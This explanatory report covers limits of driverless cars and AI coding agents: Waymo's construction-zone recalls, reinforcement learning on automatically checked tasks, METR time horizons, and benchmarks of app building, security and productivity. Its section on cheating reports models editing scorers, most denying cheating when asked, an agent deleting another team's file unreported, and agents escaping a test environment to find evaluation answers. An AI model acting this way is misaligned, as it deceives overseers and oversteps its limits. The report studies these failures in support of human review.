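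Construction zones are the clearest test of whether a fix works in new cases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. One passenger told the New York Times that in May his car swerved through cones and sped up in the closed lane while police officers shouted at it to stop. He pressed the button for help, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway by itself.

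Waymo took its cars off freeways again. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down near them, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a department spokesperson says the new incidents came after the "corrective actions" that followed the May incidents. So after two rounds of fixes, the cars still could not reliably tell when a lane was closed.

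Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). A human driver would normally remember the last signal and wait. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this second problem by 6 November, too recently to judge the result.

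Koopman told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", so the cars often don't ask for help when they need it. The San Antonio car only partly fits this description, because it did detect the water. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the rate of edge cases is falling as the company expands. They may both be right, because the fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in August 2026, and a fleet more than five times the size will have more incidents in total even if each car has half as many. But in July Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and paramedics, and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. Scripps News' *Viral Waymo crashes put driverless cars in the spotlight* reports that, months earlier, a Waymo had driven within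 feet of a man whom police had ordered to the ground.

Cars that make these mistakes can still have few serious crashes, because a car that is wrong about whether it may use a lane usually still detects and avoids the people and vehicles in it. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus recall and none from the closed freeway lanes. Avoiding objects seems to carry over well to new situations, while recognising what a stop arm, a row of cones or deep water requires carries over much less well. Avoiding objects does not prevent every collision, however. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NHTSA reports minor injuries and has opened an investigation. A human driver might have hit the child too, but a careful one might have been going very slowly with so many children around.

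### Driving wherever a person could

According to IIHS, no car can yet drive without human input under all conditions, which is known as Level 5. Waymo operates in 15 American metropolitan areas and provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, but it had offered freeway rides in only five of those areas. Since mid-November it has offered none, although it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

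Some of the limits are legal. To expand into more of Northern and Southern California, Waymo needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles, and then had to ask the state's utilities regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan (Huneycutt, 2026). A person with a California driving licence needs no further permission to drive elsewhere in the state.

Weather also limits driverless cars. The cities in Waymo's crash data get almost no snow, so the 95 percent figure doesn't cover driving in snow. Waymo started fully driverless service in Denver in the summer of 2026, so a snowy winter will be a new test. It's reasonable for a taxi service to close in a storm, and sensible people also stay at home during floods. But a person who has to go out can usually judge which streets are passable, whereas Waymo had to make that decision for its cars by closing service in four cities at once.

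The geographical limits may matter less than they used to. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion team, told the New York Times that software from one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. Waymo's pace supports his account, since four cities went fully driverless within about a month. If he is right, the cars have learned much about city driving in general, and their remaining gaps depend more on the kind of road and situation than on the particular place.

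Tesla hopes to expand even faster, but its 380,000 unsupervised miles are too few to judge its safety. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Outsiders also can't track Tesla's progress properly, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage.

NHTSA is also investigating the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin. Bode, a critic of the company, writes that Tesla put the vehicle into service without the exemption from federal safety standards that Amazon's Zoox had obtained for its robotaxi. The investigation concerns whether the Cybercab meets those standards, so its outcome won't be evidence of how well the vehicle drives.

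## How models write software, and which parts can be checked automatically

When Waymo changes how its cars respond to traffic cones, it may need months of driving to find out whether the change works. An agent that changes a program can often find out in seconds by running it. Agents rely on these quick results while working, and developers also use them to train agents. Critics conclude that models master the tasks a machine can easily check and few others.

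### How a coding agent works

Suppose an agent is building a booking website for a small clinic and now has to let patients cancel up to 24 hours before an appointment. It first lists the project's files and searches them for "appointment". The harness, the program that runs the loop, carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a short plan to add a button, check the time limit, free the slot and email the patient.

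Next it edits the files and runs the tests. Python stops with the message "can't compare offset-naive and offset-aware datetimes", because one of the two times has a time zone and the other doesn't. The model finds the line that saves appointments without a time zone, corrects it and runs the tests again. It continues until the tests pass and it reports the job finished, or until it reaches a limit on time or text.

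The harness also determines which tools the model can use and what instructions it starts with. Small changes to the harness can reorder a ranking of models, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

### Training on test results

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe how they trained an agent by reinforcement learning at Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a model that could already program, and gave it 1,700 tasks written by experts. Most of the tasks consist of a real software project and a requested change. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, and other tests check that the old features still work. The score is

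reward = share of new checks passed, if every old test still passes; otherwise 0

The model attempts each task eight times from the same starting point. The training program then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the cancellation feature has 12 new checks and 100 old tests, and the model makes four attempts. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.4.

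| Attempt | New checks passed | Old tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | +1.26 |
| B | 9 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| C | 3 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| D | 12 of 12 | 99 of 100 | 0.00 | −1.26 |

Attempt D meets the whole request but breaks an old feature, perhaps by deleting cancelled appointments that the monthly report needs. Training makes the tokens in A and B more probable and those in C and D less probable. It credits every token in an attempt equally, so if A spent an hour on an approach that failed, those steps become more probable too. Over many tasks, useful steps should appear more often in the better attempts.

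Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. If the model completes a task one time in ten and the score is only pass or fail, there is a 43 percent chance that all eight attempts fail (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The attempts then have equal scores, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Even a useful score carries very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, October 2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and it carries that much only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10 percent, it carries about half a bit. Ord guessed that a model might write a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. Predicting that many tokens of existing text would give the model about three million bits.

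These are rough upper limits, and AI companies don't usually publish the length of their training attempts. Ord also accepts that learning whether a program works may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial credit adds only a little information, since 12 checks allow 13 possible scores, or at most 3.7 bits.

Developers compensate by having models make many attempts. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Alibaba trained its Qwen3-Coder model in 20,000 environments running in parallel. Developers can do this only if scoring each attempt takes little computation.

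### What a machine can check on the clinic's website

Some parts of the clinic's site are easy to score this way, and others are not.

| Part | A machine can check at once | A person has to judge | Only use will show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout | Buttons fit on a phone and don't overlap | Whether the page is clear and looks trustworthy | How many patients give up and phone |
| Database | A saved booking comes back unchanged | Whether it records what the clinic needs | Cases nobody planned for, such as a parent booking for three children |
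| Double-booking | Simultaneous requests can't take the same slot | When staff may make an exception | How often staff work around the rule |
| Payment | The site charges a test card once and can refund it | Whether the refund rules are fair | Disputed charges and unusual cards |
| Access to patient data | One patient can't open another's page | Which staff should see which records | Attacks nobody thought to test |
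| Accessibility | Text has enough contrast and images have descriptions | Whether a blind patient can complete a booking | Problems with devices nobody tried |
| What the owner really wanted | Only what she has put into testable words | Whether a draft is what she had in mind | Whether the site makes the clinic run better |
| Upkeep after a year | Known security flaws in borrowed code | Whether another programmer can follow the code | How well it copes with changes at the clinic |

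A machine can check every part of the software to some extent, but it can check some parts more fully than others. To prevent double-booking, the site checks that 10:00 is free and then saves the booking. If two patients click at the same moment, both checks may run before either booking is saved, and both patients get the slot. A test that makes bookings one at a time will miss this error, but one that sends a hundred requests at once will probably catch it. The agent can then add a database rule against two bookings with the same doctor and start time. That rule still allows a half-hour appointment at 10:00 and another at 10:15, so the agent also needs a test for overlaps. Once someone has thought of these cases, a machine can check them thousands of times.

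It is harder to check automatically that patient data is protected. A test can log in as one patient, change the 1041 in a page's address to 1042, and confirm that the site doesn't show the other patient's appointment. It can repeat this for every page, but it can't rule out every other way in, such as a backup file that somebody left in a public folder. These flaws are another long tail of rare cases, but attackers search for them on purpose.

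Automatic accessibility checks are quick but superficial. They can calculate the contrast between text and background and confirm that every image has a description to be read aloud, but the description "image 7" would pass even though it is useless to a blind user.

Upkeep is the hardest part to use in training, because waiting a year to score an attempt is impractical. In that time, the payment company may change its system, and the clinic may hire a second doctor who works only on Tuesdays. A developer can simulate such changes now, but only those she can foresee. The old tests in the Surge tasks cover a small part of upkeep, since they penalise an agent for breaking what already works.

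### Stated tests and unstated purposes

Suppose the owner asked for a site that makes double-booking impossible, and the agent delivers one that passes every test. A mother then phones about a feverish child. The receptionist has always squeezed such patients in between two appointments, but the site blocks the booking. Although the tests matched the request exactly, the owner wanted only to prevent accidental double-bookings. She never mentioned the deliberate ones because she didn't think of them as double-bookings.

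An agent can also miss the purpose by writing tests that share its mistakes. If it assumes every appointment lasts 30 minutes, it will probably test the site only with 30-minute appointments. Mehta and colleagues found this kind of narrow testing when they compared failed and successful attempts at the same tasks. Other failed attempts dropped a requirement, broke an old feature or relied on an assumption the model never checked. Most failures on one benchmark were near misses, and the median failed attempt still passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. An owner who clicks through a few pages could easily think such a site was finished.

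Training can widen the gap between passing the tests and doing the job, because the score rewards any code that passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says automatic checks have the advantage of not relying on a learned model of human approval, which could be wrong, so they cannot fail except by passing a bad solution. That exception is large because, as *TritonRL* (2025) points out, programming tests often miss unusual cases or parts of the request, so a model can learn to write code that passes without doing the job.

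*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier Surge AI experiment with office tasks. The team first rewarded the model for parts of a task. The model learned to do well on those parts instead of completing the task, so the team switched to one score for the whole attempt.

### What can be rerun and undone

Comparing eight attempts requires eight identical starting points, which are easy to create in software. For each attempt, the training program copies the project onto an isolated machine, lets the model work, runs the tests and deletes everything. A car company can do this only in a simulator, whereas software tests run the actual program.

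This advantage shrinks once the site is in use. If a new version is faulty, the developer can restore yesterday's code in a minute, just as Waymo can put an older version of its software back into its cars. In both cases, restoring the code often doesn't undo the consequences. The developer can't take back 400 emails telling patients that their appointments are cancelled, or make a stranger forget a medical record.

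### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

The first half of the critics' claim is too strong. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. The agents were far from mastering such code, even though it should be easy to measure whether it works and how fast it runs.

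The second half, "little else", is more important. If it were true, training on one checkable subject would do little for any other. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test of this in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its score on the 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex rose from 58.5 to 82.9 percent, although the training included almost no programming.

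Other studies have found that training on software can improve other skills, and the reverse. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that was trained only on fixing software problems and improved on five other tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. In Surge AI's office experiment, the model practised with spreadsheets, calendars and files but did no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 repair jobs in real software projects, still rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. It ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of attempts, up from 37.5 percent. It may have learned to check its work, which is useful in both kinds of job. However, this was a single training run by a company with an interest in the result, and the model was first trained to imitate a stronger one.

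Whether training a model in mathematics improves its other skills depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that other developers had tuned for mathematics, and most had not improved in other subjects. The team then trained two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. The first copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 69 to 42 percent. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and scored 70 percent. It also improved at programming, while the first copy got worse. Reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities less than imitation did, perhaps because it uses answers the model itself produces.

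But gains from reinforcement learning don't always carry over either. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse, the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found. Training on code also made one model format its answers so rigidly that the scoring program couldn't read some of them in other subjects. The training environment seems to matter too. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding small amounts of irrelevant content to what agents see in training helped them cope with unfamiliar environments.

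Ord suggests that because reinforcement learning provides so little information, models will improve on the tasks developers choose and gain much less elsewhere. DeepMind's early Atari programs fit this pattern, since training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. The Surge coding run used 13,824 attempts. Even at four bits each, their scores totaled about 7 kilobytes, roughly two pages of plain text. That is far too little to teach a model programming, but the model's success rate at adding features to existing projects rose from 31 to 43 percent. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned a better way of finishing work, which could plausibly be useful in many tasks. The Atari programs had no broad knowledge to draw on. However, all the tests in the Surge coding study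 were checkable, so it provides no direct evidence about whether the agent would understand the clinic's owner any better.

Yin and colleagues found less favourable results for open-ended work. They also had a language model judge their models' answers in ordinary conversation. Training on mathematics raised the score on one such test from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on conversation, with rewards from a second model that had learned human preferences, raised it to 61.2. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3, so more such training would probably not have closed the gap.

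The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 is too large to count as "little else", but some of it may come from learning to give a complete answer, because the starting model had not been trained to hold a conversation. The judge and the model that gave the rewards may also score the same kinds of answers highly. On a second conversation test, though, the gap remained after an adjustment for length and formatting.

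The most relevant evidence on stronger models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but even the more favourable one places models' ability at this work well below their ability in mathematics.

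In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that critics confuse models being worse at a task with models not improving at it. He points to a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that both experts and models have scored. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models' scores will be as good as the experts' in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November.

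This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to mathematics and code, but it doesn't show that skill carries over from them to other work. Developers may have trained the models on legal work directly. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that data companies are hiring lawyers to write realistic securities filings and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring criteria. AI companies pay billions for such data, which suggests that checkable tasks don't teach these skills well enough, although the companies may also buy it to improve faster.

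The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how scoring criteria of this kind, called rubrics, let developers use reinforcement learning where no automatic check exists. For the clinic, a rubric might include whether an anxious patient could find the emergency number within a few seconds. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of draft pages, making a judgement that once needed a person, though less reliably. The set of tasks that are easy to check can therefore change, and a model's weakness at a task today may only mean that nobody has yet developed a good way to score it. Rubrics don't help with the receptionist's feverish patients, though, unless somebody at the clinic mentions them or the agent asks.

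## How well models build software

The most exact figures on coding agents come from tasks with automatic scoring, because work that a machine can check is the easiest to measure. Studies in which professionals judge the result are slower and smaller, but they come closer to what the clinic's owner would want to know, and their results are less favorable to the agents.

### How long a task can a model finish?

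METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person rather than the model. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

To time a task, METR has software engineers attempt it, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Models then attempt the same task several times, and a program scores every attempt. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

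ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. At a 50 percent chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = 4.2/0.6 = 7, and the 50 percent horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. On this curve, the model completes 65 percent of 64-minute tasks and 35 percent of 256-minute tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is only 26 minutes, so few people would leave it to do a two-hour task unsupervised.

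In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set from 170 to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Then METR began to run out of hard tasks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model's horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March her forecast already felt much too conservative, though she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

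The interval is so wide because the set has few long tasks and models fail few of them. Many of the human times are also guesses. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its ability.

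On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. If that pace held from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the best models would reach around 80 hours, or two working weeks, by December. Starting from either end of Opus 4.6's interval gives a range of 36 to 450 hours, so the pace of growth is much better established than the current level.

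Models did worse on work that requires judgement and gives no quick feedback. METR describes the best of the AI-designed evaluations as borderline useful, a slightly kinder verdict than the one Newsroom America relayed. Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June. On an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, and on difficult software tasks it sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

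### How far to trust the horizon

METR originally assumed that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. They found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that took about 2 minutes. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's graph.

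The correction mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the graph was almost identical to METR's. So METR's graph seems to be a good record of how ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful. But they warn that tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours may include another flat stretch, which a method that assumes a straight line would miss.

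METR also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task usually all succeed or all fail. This was true of 83 percent of the sets of attempts, compared with the about 60 percent implied by METR's fitted curves. A model with a two-hour horizon, meaning a 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks, can apparently do some of those tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so running it again after a failure helps less than the 50 percent figure suggests.

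METR's calculation treats the human times as exact, but they are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one engineer and another would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting the engineers' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

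METR's estimate of the doubling time could also be biased. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical engineer would need. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and horizons would be doubling faster. Only METR has the data to check this.

METR's estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When it moved to its larger set in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent.

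A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike ordinary work, since each comes with full instructions and an automatic scorer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

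Naam is criticizing the forecasts, not METR's own measurements. The forecasts convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, into an estimated horizon. The companies' figures may be low because staff give a model the jobs they expect it to struggle with, but it would take a great deal of such selection to produce a factor of 33. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be left alone with 12 hours of ordinary work.

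### Building a whole application

Most coding benchmarks test whether a model can repair code or add a single feature. Vibe Code Bench, which the testing company Vals AI published in early 2026, tests whether a model can build a whole web application from a written specification. Another AI agent then opens the application in a browser and carries out sequences of actions a user would take. The benchmark has 100 applications and 964 of these sequences, and the best of the 16 models in the original paper scored about 60 percent. Models that tested their own work while building tended to do better.

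An automatic grader that clicks through a site can make mistakes. When the benchmark's developers compared different graders, including people, some pairs agreed on over 90 percent of steps and others on only about a third. A score therefore depends partly on the grader. The models in that paper are also older and much weaker than those of autumn 2026, so 60 percent is a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

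Newer agents can do some of this clicking themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can create a website and then check that its features work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary software through the screen, it scored 72.6 percent, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that can use the booking page it built may notice that a banner covers the cancel button, which a test of the code alone could easily miss. But the model still lost more than a quarter of the marks on OSWorld 2.0, so it shouldn't be the only one to check the site before it opens.

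The best general model isn't necessarily the best at software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score on Epoch's index, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. The next OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the same pattern. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. If the tasks are spread evenly across the fields, that judgment is based on about 19 of them.

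A review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, reached a similar conclusion from trials on real projects. Fable 5.1 did better on complicated apps. GPT-6 Astra produced designs the reviewers wanted to keep, but it often added text and interface elements that the task didn't need. This is one team's impression, but tests rarely penalise such additions. A booking page with three unrequested panels can confuse a patient even if its booking form passes every check.

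### Whether professionals accept the work

The people who maintain a software project have to read and maintain its code, so they judge a change on more than whether it works. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes to their code and would have declined to merge roughly half of those that had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about two-thirds of them. METR's estimate of one half allows for this strictness. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and got only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. So we can't infer from the study how many changes by the agents of late 2026 would be acceptable, or how many rejected changes an agent could have fixed after a short note.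 The study does show that a benchmark score based on tests alone can be about twice as high as one based on what maintainers would accept.

Epoch AI has tried the same approach on its own work, very little of which is programming. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI models some of his tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. It covers jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools, and Epoch grades their output by the standards it applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65 percent.

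In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, the analysis of a data centre.

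Work that scores 82 percent can still be unusable, because the missing part may be essential. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about using a model to judge whether its own website is good enough.

These tasks came from one organisation and were graded by people who knew what they wanted, and most clients are less exacting than a research group. But building a website also involves planning the project, choosing what to leave out and making pages look right. Fable 5.2 led a model with nearly the same benchmark score by 17 points, which suggests that real work depends on abilities the benchmarks measure badly. The leading Claude model also improved by about 17 points between the two rounds, so a shortfall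 in November 2026 may not last long.

### Security flaws

A web application can work as intended and still expose private data to strangers. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark of 392 tasks, tested for this by having models write the server side of web applications and then attacking the results. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

SusVibes, a benchmark from late 2025, used 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61 percent of them, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were both working and secure. The gap is partly explained by the choice of requests, since the human programmer who originally implemented each feature had also introduced a security flaw.

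Both results come from models that are now well out of date, so neither gives a rate for the agents of December 2026. But requests and the tests based on them still seldom cover what an attacker shouldn't be able to do, which is the cause of the problem. The owner can reduce the risk by asking for a separate security review, preferably from an agent that didn't write the code and hasn't seen the notes of the one that did. She still needs somebody who can judge whether the review was thorough.

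### Cheating on the tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, for example by editing the scoring program. METR had to change or remove some of its time-horizon tasks partly because models could easily cheat on them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

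In December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

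| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Cheating rates among models this capable differ by a factor of nearly 80, so cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training on automatic checks. Some developers have evidently found ways to reduce it.

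Even with a low rate of cheating, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 jobs a day would see about eight cases a day if its jobs were like Gray Swan's scenarios. Its jobs may well be different, because a test for cheating has to give the agent some way to cheat, and many ordinary jobs don't. Rare cases can also be serious. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

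The clinic should keep the final tests where the agent can't change them and have a person read what the agent deleted.

### Do programmers work faster?

Code that a model writes in minutes saves no time if a person then spends hours correcting it. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with AI either allowed or not allowed. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected to be 24 percent faster, and even afterwards they believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

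The original trial's result is no longer a good estimate of how much AI changes developers' speed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a longer replication, and METR published the first results in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the original trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were about 4 percent faster, with an interval that also included a slowdown.

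By then the trial had become hard to run because many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. METR therefore considered its estimates unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

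That is a large gain from changing models, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent slowdown. It also used a single task with an exact measure of success, the kind on which agents do best. A faster programmer may not mean a faster project if reviewing and deciding take up most of the time. The same caution applies to AI research, where METR has separately tried to measure how much AI speeds up a whole company.

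### Which parts still need a person

An agent can now build most of the clinic's site, including the pages, the database, the payment connection and the tests, and can do much of the repair work when something breaks. These jobs resemble the tasks on which time horizons have grown fastest. A developer who once wrote this code would spend more of her time specifying and reading it.

Somebody still has to find out that the receptionist squeezes in children with fevers, and decide whether the site should allow it. An agent can ask about exceptions, but the owner has to answer. METR's observations of Mythos 5 suggest that an agent can misread even a detailed answer. The owner also still has to choose between acceptable designs and notice when a feature nobody requested makes the page worse.

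A person should also approve anything the clinic can't undo, such as opening patient records to the internet or emailing every patient at once. For upkeep, an agent can fix most reported faults, but none of these benchmarks runs for a year, so they give little evidence of whether the code will still be easy to change when the clinic hires its second doctor.

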